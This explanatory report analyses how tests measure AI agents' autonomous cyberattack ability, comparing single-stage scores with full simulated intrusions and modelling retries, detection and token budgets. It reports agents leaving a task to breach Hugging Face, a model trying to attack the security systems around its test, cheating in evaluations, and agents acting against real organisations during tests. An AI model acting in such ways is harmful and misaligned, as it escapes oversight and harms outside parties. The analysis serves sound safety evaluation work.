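ExploitGym, one benchmark in the system card, covers one part of an attack, turning a known flaw into a working exploit. An incident involving this benchmark had already shown that an agent may not stay within a task. The OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 had been working on ExploitGym and went well beyond it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a follow-up test that used ExploitGym's hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about Astra's behaviour, but scores on the original tasks would not have revealed the difference. A test designed for one stage of an attack isolates that stage only if the agent stays within it.

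#### From the rating to safeguards

OpenAI's threat model for Astra is broader than most of its tests. In the GPT-6 Astra card, the company says it assesses risk at the level of operations and campaigns, because a user can combine individually harmless steps from several sessions, accounts and products into an attack. GTG-1002 deceived Claude in a similar way.

The rating affected Astra's development as well as its release. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical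 capabilities* (2026) that smaller-scale training was continuing while the largest planned training run remained on hold. The company also promised to revise the framework.

OpenAI still uses the Critical level. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, includes a section on tests for Critical cyber capabilities. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber test in five hours, according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

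When OpenAI released the first Astra model on 3 September, it initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. For other users, it trained the model to refuse more requests and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions. It also expanded the context its monitoring systems use for accounts it considers high-risk, which should make it harder for an attacker to hide an operation by splitting it into separate conversations.

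## Can scores for single stages be combined into a judgement about a whole operation?

Testers can turn stage scores into a rough estimate for a whole operation, but the same scores are consistent with very different estimates. The estimate depends largely on whether an agent can retry after a failure, whether its failures have a common cause, and how much each mistake sets it back. A test of one stage usually measures none of these factors, so stage scores can make a model look much safer or much more dangerous than it is.

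### From seven stages to one operation

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argued that states could soon build fully autonomous cyber weapons. They gave examples of AI helping at each stage of the kill chain. They concluded that automating an attack from start to finish was technically feasible because AI models "already support every phase of the Cyber Kill Chain".

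They made an exception for the seventh stage, where an attacker has to decide what to do inside a messy real network. They thought nobody yet had reliable software for such decisions, but that the remaining problem was "systems integration rather than fundamental capability".

Dubber and Lazar's examples come from different systems. One summarises public information, another drafts deceptive e-mails, and a third hides messages in social media posts. "Support" also covers anything from translating stolen documents to completing a stage almost independently. The examples show that some AI system can help at each stage, but not that one system can complete them all. Integration, as Dubber and Lazar use the term, also includes orchestration, which may well be the hardest part.

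Later events have supported their conclusion. GTG-1002's agents did most of the hands-on work in the 2025 espionage campaign, and a year later Vapor Panda's agents changed course by themselves after failures. But a correct conclusion doesn't make the argument sound, because a similar list for computer worms would have made autonomous attackers look imminent decades ago.

### Ten steps at 80%

Suppose an operation needs ten steps, and a model succeeds at each 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances at any other, the model's chance of getting all ten right is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%.

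Now let the agent retry each failed step once. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The chance of success rises to 96% for each step and to about 66% for the whole operation. With two retries, each step succeeds 99.2% of the time and the whole operation about 92% of the time. In general, for *n* steps with a success rate of *p* and *r* retries each:

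chance of completing the operation = (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*r* + 1))^*n*

The model is equally capable in all three cases. A tester who knows only that it scores 80% on each step can't tell whether the operation would usually fail or nearly always succeed.

Researchers often use the version without retries to explain why agents struggle with long tasks. In an example from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), if an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of an error-free run falls below one half at 69 steps. The paper treats this only as a baseline, because an agent may recover from an error. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a related rule, under which doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of success, so 80% becomes 64%. The rule assumes that the agent fails at a constant rate, but Ord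 has since concluded that the rate probably isn't constant, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026).

### When failures share a cause

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent of one another and that the retries are too, and both are strong assumptions. Suppose instead that an agent misunderstands one network in five so badly that it fails every step there, however often it retries, but succeeds at every step on the other four. It still scores 80% on each step, but its chance of completing the whole operation is now also 80%.

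| Cause of failure | No retries | One retry per step | Two retries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, independently at each attempt | 11% | 66% | 92% |
| One lasting problem that affects every step | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A shared cause therefore makes an agent without retries look better and an agent with two retries look worse. An agent without retries can also do worse than 11%. If every run went wrong at exactly two of the ten steps, and each step was equally likely to be one of them, the agent would score 80% on every step and never finish. Without retries, an agent that scores 80% on each of the ten steps could complete anywhere from 0% to 80% of its runs.

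Real agents' failures seem to share causes. Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which agents attempted the same tasks several times. In 83% of cases all the attempts had the same outcome, compared with the 60% or so expected if the attempts were independent. This suggests that trying again helps less than the arithmetic implies, although these were fresh attempts at whole tasks, and an agent that retries a step after seeing what went wrong might do better.

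Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested the multiplication directly, though with requests between ordinary business programs instead of attacks. They gave 19 models single tasks and also chains of up to 20 linked tasks built from the same material. The models passed 93% of the single tasks. Multiplying the single-task scores predicted that they would complete 41% of the 20-task chains, but they completed 74%. (These chain figures leave out two of the eleven sets of tasks, in which no model completed the full chain. With them, the models completed 61%.)

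Wan and colleagues think part of the gap comes from grading, because they checked only the final task and the earlier results that later tasks depended on. Successful runs on the 20-task chains typically made 14 requests, fewer than one per task, so the agents evidently skipped some of the work. The rest of the gap seems to come from a cause the tasks share, since a model that copes with the early tasks in a given setting tends to cope with the later ones. Both explanations could apply to an intrusion. An attacker may not need every stage on the tester's list, and an agent that understands a network well has an advantage at every stage.

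But stage scores can also be too high. In four experiments, Zhao asked two freely available models to carry out a series of small steps, then asked for twice as many. Accuracy on the steps common to both versions fell every time, largely because the models had more to keep track of. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models also make more mistakes when they can see their own earlier ones. A model may therefore do worse at a late stage of a long operation than it did when tested on that stage alone.

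*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that multiplying the success rates of steps, as if they were independent, is a useful starting point but not a confirmed law. Runs tend either to go well or to derail completely, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which. An average of 50% could describe an agent that always gets halfway and poses no immediate danger, or one that is an immediate danger because it completes half of its operations, even though it fails badly in the rest.

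### Can better probabilities fix the multiplication?

Multiplying the steps is perfectly valid if each probability already takes the earlier steps into account. For two steps, the rule is:

chance of both = chance of the first × chance of the second, given that the first succeeded

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to estimate the expected harm from attacks that pass through the kill chain. The rule works even if the stages aren't independent, provided the second probability comes from runs in which the agent completed the first stage itself. A typical stage test instead starts from a state the tester has prepared. Anterola and colleagues say they neglect correlation between stages and that their numbers are illustrative.

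SaferAI's risk models use expert estimates to handle this problem. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe how nine cybersecurity experts estimated the chance of success at each ATT&CK tactic in one ransomware scenario, assuming success at the previous tactic and a given score on a benchmark. A language model simulated experts to produce the estimates for eight other scenarios. The tactics don't have to follow the order an attacker would use, so the method can handle an intruder who moves back and forth between them.

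The experts' estimates still have to account for backtracking, though. If an attacker moves between machines six times, the expert has to imagine all six moves, allow for the later ones being easier because the attacker can reuse a method that worked, and give one number for all six. The models also treat each tactic as a complete success or failure, include only one path through the attack, and leave out how defenders might adapt. Murray and colleagues list help with strategy and planning as future work, so orchestration is largely missing here too. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

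### The chance of being noticed

So far, we have assumed that a failed attempt has no consequences for the agent. In a real network, any action might alert a defender. Suppose each action has a 1% chance of doing so, and an operation takes 200 actions. If the chances are independent, the agent has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99^200) of being noticed at least once.

A test of one stage could easily miss this. If the operation had ten stages of 20 actions each, the agent would get through any single stage unnoticed about 82% of the time, which looks fairly stealthy. Retries increase the chance of detection because they add actions.

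The two calculations show how much an estimate depends on assumptions about retries and alerts. An agent that scores 80% on each of ten steps has an 11% chance of completing the operation without retries and a 92% chance with two retries per step. If the operation takes 200 actions and any alert ends it, a 13% chance of avoiding alerts throughout reduces the chance of completion to about 12% (0.92 × 0.13).

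This last figure is probably too low for many real networks. Alerts share causes, just as failures do, so an agent on a network with no monitoring can take 200 actions as safely as one. An alert also may not stop the agent. At the rate CrowdStrike recorded for Vapor Panda's agents, 200 commands would take eight minutes, so a defender who reads the alert an hour later may be too late.

### What a single-stage test leaves out

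Scores for single stages leave out recovery from mistakes, among other things. *ASIWorld* (2026) tested agents in a survival game and found that most eventually recovered when the game reported an error, though often only after much trial and error. They did worse when errors went unreported, and lost track of details over long runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) similarly concludes that long runs fail mainly because an agent doesn't notice its first error, not because it makes errors often.

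For an intruder, a rejected password is a reported error, while a false belief about which computer holds the valuable data is a hidden one that may cause trouble only several stages later. GTG-1002's agents made hidden errors when they invented findings, which people had to catch. A single-stage test usually ends before such an error has any consequences.

A stage test also removes the need to carry information forward. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated security testing, points out that testers who prepare the starting state of each stage create idealised conditions and cut off information that would have passed between stages. In a full run, the agent might have missed something it needed that the tester supplied, or learned something useful that the tester left out. The agent also starts a stage test with no earlier mistakes in its notes. *The Long-Horizon Task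 Mirage?* (2026) describes how, in a continuous run, a small early mistake can stay in those notes and later steps build on it as if it were true.

The chance of overall success also depends on whether an attacker can try more than one route. Suppose there are two independent ways into a network, with success rates of 30% and 40%. Murray and colleagues distinguish between an attacker who can try both and one who has to choose. The attacker who has to choose succeeds 40% of the time at best. The attacker who can try both fails only if both routes fail, and so succeeds 58% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.6). A person with limited time often has to choose, while an agent may be able to try everything. Testing each route separately would give the same scores, 30% and 40%, in both cases.

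Finally, a success rate doesn't show how many attempts an operation takes. If an agent can repeat just the step that failed, ten steps that each succeed 80% of the time take 12.5 attempts on average (10 ÷ 0.8). If each failure sends it back to the beginning, for example because defenders have reset the machine it was using, the average is about 42. The agent eventually succeeds in both cases if it can keep trying, but the second operation takes more than three times as many attempts and gives defenders far more to notice.

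### Can an agent go round a weak stage?

These omissions affect bottleneck analysis, in which testers concentrate on the stages that take attackers the most effort. The method assumes that a stage that holds people back will also hold back an agent, unless the model is good at that stage. This is true if every route to the goal passes through the stage, the agent's failures there are lasting, and nobody else can do the work for it. An operation can't succeed more often than its least reliable indispensable step, so high scores elsewhere can't make up for a model's complete inability to do that step.

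If the failures are due to chance, however, retries can make a weak stage reliable. An agent may be able to keep guessing how a program works on its own computer, where no defender is watching, but not keep guessing a password on a system that locks the account after three wrong guesses.

The agent may also avoid the stage, for example by using access that an earlier intruder left behind, or look for a target where the stage is easy. The arithmetic used for detection then favours the attacker. An agent with only a 1% chance of breaking into any one organisation has an 87% chance of breaching at least one of 200, if the chances are independent. An agent's weakness at one stage therefore protects a particular hospital much better than it protects hospitals in general.

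Orchestration is harder to avoid because every route needs it. If Dubber and Lazar were right that autonomous decision-making was the weakest link in 2025, an agent working alone could not have avoided the problem by taking another route. But people can make the decisions instead, as GTG-1002's operators partly did. A weakness in orchestration may therefore limit an attack's autonomy much more than it limits the harm.

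Testers can measure how much a weak stage matters by replacing the model's work there with a correct answer and seeing whether the rest of the operation improves. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *PentestEval*, did this in 12 simulated attacks on websites, with three runs of each. Their models are now old, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest, but the pattern is still instructive:

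| Work that experts supplied | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| A list of possible weaknesses | 50% |
| A list of only the weaknesses that applied to the target | 53% |
| The choice of which weakness to attack next | 67% |

With 36 runs in each row, supplying the first list added seven successes, narrowing it down added one, and choosing the next target added five. The nine models' average stage score was lowest for choosing what to attack (0.25) and slightly higher for listing weaknesses (0.29), yet supplying the list added more successes. A gap of two runs could easily be chance, but it shows that the stage with the lowest score isn't necessarily the most important bottleneck. Even with all three kinds of help, a third of the runs failed, so writing and running the attack was also a bottleneck.

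Multiplying the stage scores would have badly underestimated the result of the full sequence here. The average scores for listing weaknesses, narrowing them down, choosing one and writing a working attack multiply to about 1%, but the full sequence achieved 31%. The stage scores were averages over nine models, and most of these scores measured agreement with the experts' answers rather than the chance of success. An attacker who finds one usable weakness and misses nine gets a poor score for the list but may still break in.

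### The case for testing stages

Stage tests are still useful. They are quick to run, so a developer can repeat them on every new model, and each run can start from the same conditions. Most importantly, they can show where a model fails. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that their model often made simple mistakes in typing commands and defaulted to generic strategies. A developer might expect the next model to fix the first problem more easily than the second, but would have no basis for that forecast knowing only that an operation had failed.

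Tests of whole operations can also understate a model's abilities. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) argues that an early error can cascade through the later stages and hide what the model could have done there. Suppose a model succeeds at the first of ten steps only 10% of the time and at each of the other nine 80% of the time. Without retries, it completes about 1.3% of operations. A tester who ran 20 operations would have a 76% chance of seeing no successes, and might conclude that the model was far from dangerous. If the next version reached 80% on the first step, its overall success rate would rise eightfold, to 11%. Stage tests would have shown beforehand that the low success rate was mostly due to the first step.

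Scores for single stages can also correct a wrong diagnosis. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on a security task in which it had to find a piece of information, do something else, and then use the information. The model often failed, and checkpoints showed that in many failed runs it had never found the information, although the failures had looked like forgetting. The model found the information in 95.4% of runs when given a hint about how to look for it, compared with 65.5% when given a message of the same length with no useful guidance.

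When Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same hint made the model less likely to find the information, and many failures now came later in the task. The bottleneck can evidently change from one model to the next, and a developer who keeps testing the same stage may miss the change. This is a reason to repeat stage tests often and not to rely on a fixed selection of stages.

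*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) notes that stage scores reveal bottlenecks that a pass-or-fail result hides, but take much more work to prepare because somebody has to define success at every stage. They also make different systems harder to compare. Some testers therefore let an agent attempt the whole task and record which stages it reaches. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026) does this for 20 attacks on known software flaws, with milestones grouped into five phases. This approach keeps much of the diagnostic value of stage tests while requiring the agent to deal with its own earlier mistakes.

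## What do simulations of a complete attack measure?

A simulation of a complete attack measures whether an agent can get from a starting point in a made-up network to a final goal without help. Unlike in a test of a single stage, nobody resets the agent along the way. By December 2026, OpenAI's best models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) hardest simulation. But many simulations still score progress along a route their designers set in advance, and the scores rarely show how often the agent went back to scouting after it began to attack.

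### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a small company's weakly defended network. The full attack, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The range follows an enterprise kill chain, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Agents start with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

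In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

The three complete runs raise the average to 22 steps. They account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven runs averaged about 18, not far ahead of Opus 4.6.

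Capture-the-flag scores would have given little idea of this difference. Digital Watch reports that on AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 71%, Mythos Preview 69% and GPT-5.4 52%. GPT-5.4 was less than 20 percentage points behind the other two, but it never took over the whole network in The Last Ones. Mythos Preview sometimes did, and GPT-5.5 did in two of ten attempts.

AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but the model got stuck on the range's ordinary computers, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

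The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The earlier version had completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, but the improvement could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would lead by at least that much in about 18% of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result is harder to dismiss because no model had completed that range before.

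### Zero Energy

AISI published results for a much harder range, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted way through, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The results below come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

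| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A fault in the testing infrastructure cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headlines was the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range, and some reports contrasted the two figures. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it. A comparison with human attackers would require people to attempt the same range.

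The models got through by forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI called this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in its ranges before. It looks much more like continuous operation than a sequence of 32 known steps, because when an experiment fails, the agent goes back to look for another explanation.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which is unlikely to be mere luck. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of doing the same. But every run targeted the same network, so the result is weak evidence about how the model would do elsewhere. In all the runs, a misconfiguration also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. Thesis9 reports that the models effectively began as attackers who already had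 a foothold, and that AISI will test starting with and without one separately in the next version. Until then, it is hard to say how much of the success depended on the misconfiguration.

The range was easier than a real company's network in some ways and harder in others. It had automated security controls but no active defender. It also had no cloud systems or real users, which left the agents with less to search but fewer ways in. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look anything up.

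AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. The results add evidence on novel attacks carried out from start to finish, the half of the threshold that had little public evidence in September.

This result probably concerns a different kind of difficulty from Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra never succeeded against a fully hardened target. Irregular's hardest challenges require breaking into a single well-protected product. A network of well-protected products can still be vulnerable because of how somebody connected them, as the misconfiguration in Zero Energy illustrates.

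AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect public use. Safeguards offer less protection once similar abilities reach models that anyone can download and modify. In July, AISI had found that two leading downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier (AI Security Institute, *Updates on AISI's work*).

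### How the token budget changes the result

An agent may reread its record of the attempt before every action, which uses up its token budget quickly. If that record averages 100,000 tokens, a budget of 100 million tokens allows about 1,000 actions. The budget therefore limits how long the agent can keep trying and how many times it can go back to an earlier step.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) charts the share of the 32 steps in The Last Ones that five models completed as they used more tokens. Three of the models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off at a low score, and the newer version of Mythos Preview at a high one.

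To decide whether a model was still improving, McFadyen and colleagues compared its score at the full budget with its score at half the budget:

rate of improvement = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀(2)

Dividing the difference by log₁₀(2), about 0.3, gives the percentage points gained per tenfold increase in tokens. The remaining growth counted as weak if this rate was below 1.

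That threshold is very low for this range. With five runs of 32 steps, one more step in one run raises the average score by about 0.6 percentage points, which is a rate of about 2. A model could therefore count as still improving because one run completed one extra step between 50 and 100 million tokens, while a model that had levelled off gained nothing in any run.

Mythos Preview may have stopped improving partly because a run that has finished the range can't improve any further. But the runs that were unfinished at 50 million tokens got no further with another 50 million, so their failures seem to have been the kind that retries don't fix. Claude Mythos Preview's earlier version was still improving at 100 million tokens, so the newer one either got stuck sooner or finished before the budget ran out.

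On capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. A low score on a small budget may therefore mean only that the model ran out of tokens. Small-budget tests are likely to underestimate models by more over time, since newer models generally make better use of large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers publish scores across a range of budgets and compare models at equal budgets.

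A large budget can go into one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, counting ten short attempts as a success if at least one of them worked:

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts, same total budget |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult medical questions | 50% | 78% |
| Difficult questions from many academic fields | 42% | 61% |
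| Tasks on a computer's command line | 66% | 72% |
| Fixing and extending software | 67% | 70% |
| Research-level mathematics | 63% | 65% |

Splitting the budget helped greatly with questions a model answers from its own knowledge. It helped much less when the model used tools and its earlier actions had lasting effects, as they do in an intrusion. Newer models also gained less from splitting. This suggests a single continuous run is a fairly good use of an attacker's tokens, although McFadyen and colleagues did not make the comparison on a cyber range.

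In very long runs, the agent's record outgrows what the model can read at once. In the main experiments, whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffolding replaced its older parts with a summary written by the model. The agent then had to rely on that summary for anything older.

Real attackers may use far more tokens than any of these tests allow. In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's agents used 1.4 billion tokens for planning, 14 times AISI's limit for an entire attempt at The Last Ones.

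### How fast are the scores rising?

The best-known estimates of progress in autonomous cyber capability come from self-contained tasks rather than simulations of complete attacks. AISI bases its estimates on its narrow suite of these tasks because two ranges were too few to show a trend. It reports the estimates as time horizons. For example, it gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes, which means the model succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes.

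In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran a separate study with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Small differences in doubling time make a large difference over a year:

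| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, software tasks since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than AISI's trend predicted. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and at one doubling every 4.7 months its 16 minutes would have grown to about 45 minutes by April 2026. Mythos Preview instead succeeded every time at all six of AISI's longest tasks, each of which takes an expert at least eight hours. (Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time on these tasks, so this overstates the break somewhat.)

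By then the tasks were too easy to show the models' limits. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and without a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Leaving out any one model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it did not depend on a single release.

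The token cap affects how fast models seem to improve, as well as their scores. If newer models gain most from extra tokens, a small fixed budget limits them most and makes progress look slower than it is. The AI Security Institute reports that its later work confirmed that raising the cap changes how fast the best models seem to be improving.

None of these figures can be converted into a doubling time for complete attacks. A model with a time horizon of 20 hours on security puzzles would not necessarily finish a 20-hour intrusion, because an intrusion involves many problems that depend on each other rather than just one. The ranges give only a rough idea of the pace of progress. In April, only Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra was completing a significantly harder range in every attempt.

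### Irregular's branching scenarios

Irregular's CyScenarioBench falls between tests with a single planted route and tests on a network with no planted route. Its complete attack scenarios are based on attack trees, so an agent that fails on one branch may be able to use another, and testers can still judge its progress against the scenario's plan.

According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, models often do well at individual tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in sequence, follow a branching operation or repair their own errors. Irregular concludes that tests of individual tasks "underestimate operational risk". That conclusion doesn't follow, because a test that misses these failures would overestimate the risk.

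Irregular's later results support its conclusion better. Its *Model Evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, from December 2025, solved none of the scenarios despite strong results on some individual tasks. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 27% and GPT-6 Astra 59%, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Once a model has most of the individual skills, better orchestration can make it much more dangerous without raising its scores on individual tasks much.

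Evasion may be an example. GPT-5.2-Codex had an average success rate of 49% on Irregular's evasion tasks, and GPT-6 Astra had 52%. A developer who tracked only evasion would have seen almost no difference between the two models, even though the first solved no scenarios and the second solved most of them. Irregular may have changed its tasks between the two evaluations, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The scenarios may also require little stealth, in which case success in them would be weaker evidence about attacks on a closely monitored network.

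#### Rating the difficulty of a scenario

A success rate of 59% means little without knowing how hard the scenarios are. Irregular's SOLVE rates the difficulty of individual cyber tasks, and SOLVE+ extends it to whole scenarios. A high SOLVE+ score means that an operation is difficult, but it doesn't measure whether any model can carry it out.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* argues that scenario-based tests have become critical because models are reaching the top scores on many tests of specific tasks. An expert may need weeks or months to complete a whole operation. Averaging the difficulty of the steps would not capture this, because an operation made up of easy steps can still be hard. For example, in an operation of ten simple steps, most attempts might fail if the attacker has to notice at step nine that a guess at step two was wrong.

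Difficulty for a person is also a poor guide to difficulty for a model. Irregular sorted the challenges in FrontierCyber, its test on real software and hardware, into four levels:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. The difficulty levels showed which challenges neither model could solve but otherwise predicted their success poorly. AISI similarly cautions that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. A rating such as SOLVE+ can still help testers avoid comparing an easy set of scenarios with a difficult one, but a model that solves a scenario rated 5 may not be able to solve everything rated 4.

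### How far do these tests escape the stages?

All of these tests let the agent decide what to do next, so none of them forces it to finish scouting before it attacks. In that respect they have left the stages behind. They still depend on stages, or at least on a planned sequence, to different degrees in where they start and what they score:

| Test | Way to the goal | Main results |
|---|---|---|
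| The Last Ones | A planted route of 32 steps | Steps completed and complete runs |
| Cooling Tower | A planted route of 7 steps | Complete runs |
| CyScenarioBench | Attack trees with branches | Scenarios solved |
| Zero Energy | No planted route | Complete runs, time and cost |

A "complete" attack in AISI's ranges also leaves out choosing a victim and getting a first foothold. The agent starts inside the network, by design in The Last Ones and partly by accident in Zero Energy. In Google DeepMind's survey of past attacks, the three stages before exploitation made up about 63% of the average cost. The comparison is loose because an agent inside a range still has to scout and prepare attacks. But an agent that can try hundreds of organisations may have its greatest advantage in the steps the ranges omit.

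Counting steps along a planted route can also hide differences in ability. Suppose one agent goes straight to step 16 and stops, while another reaches step 16 after going back to scouting nine times and abandoning three plans. Both score 16, though the second has shown much more ability to recover from failure. The published results might show that difference only as a larger number of tokens. An agent that made good progress on a route the designers hadn't thought of could score lower than one that got stuck on the expected route.

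However, planted routes have the important advantage of giving early warning. Before any model had finished The Last Ones, AISI could see that successive models were getting further. Zero Energy gave much less warning. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in every run that finished. Sol's failures don't show whether it was one insight away from success or much further away, and AISI thinks that more time, more tokens or different instructions might have been enough for it to succeed.

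Some testers still use stages when they examine a whole attack. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks models with a "Cyber Weapon Index" and divides the attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to control of the network. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber security services, reports that a leading model can carry out the full kill chain on a real network by itself. The stages do little harm here, because an agent that reaches the goal has succeeded whatever order it worked in. They matter more when agents fail, because two agents that stopped at the same stage may have failed for different reasons.

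Cheating is harder to define without a planted route. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. When testers plant a route, they can say an agent cheated if it reached the goal in a way that bypassed the skill they meant to measure. But good attackers also find routes that nobody intended. The agents in Zero Energy benefited from access that AISI had given them by mistake, and a real intruder would have used a victim's mistake just as readily.

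The only boundary that testers clearly have to enforce is the one between the simulation and the outside world. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. Cutting off internet access, as AISI did for Zero Energy, prevents this, but it also takes away information and tools that a real attacker's agents would have.

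## What would a test of continuous operation need?

A test of continuous operation would need, above all, a defender who responds during the attack. Agents in existing simulations often have to recover from their own mistakes, but seldom from anything an opponent does. Evaluators have also said that tests need a penalty for setting off alarms, networks with no planted route, larger token budgets, and a comparison with what AI can do for defenders. By December 2026, separate tests had at least partly met most of these requirements, but none of the best-known tests met them all.

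A more realistic test is also more expensive, harder to repeat and harder to contain. Containment became an urgent problem in the summer of 2026, when agents from several developers acted against real people and organisations during tests.

### Active defenders

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results for Claude Mythos Preview and listed the gaps in its test ranges. The ranges had no active defenders, meaning people or systems that watch the network during a test and respond to the attack. They also lacked common security tools and did not penalize agents for actions that would have triggered an alert. AISI therefore couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. It promised future ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions.

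AISI described these gaps again in July, and Zero Energy still has no team that watches and responds. Thesis9 points out that the range can't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do real damage on a live network.

Zero Energy is thus hardened, meaning that somebody set it up carefully to make it difficult to break into, but not actively defended, because nobody reacts to an attack. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires targets to be hardened but not actively defended. This is a sensible trigger for safeguards, since many victims have nobody watching their networks. But a hospital with a good security team can't use the threshold to judge how much protection the team provides.

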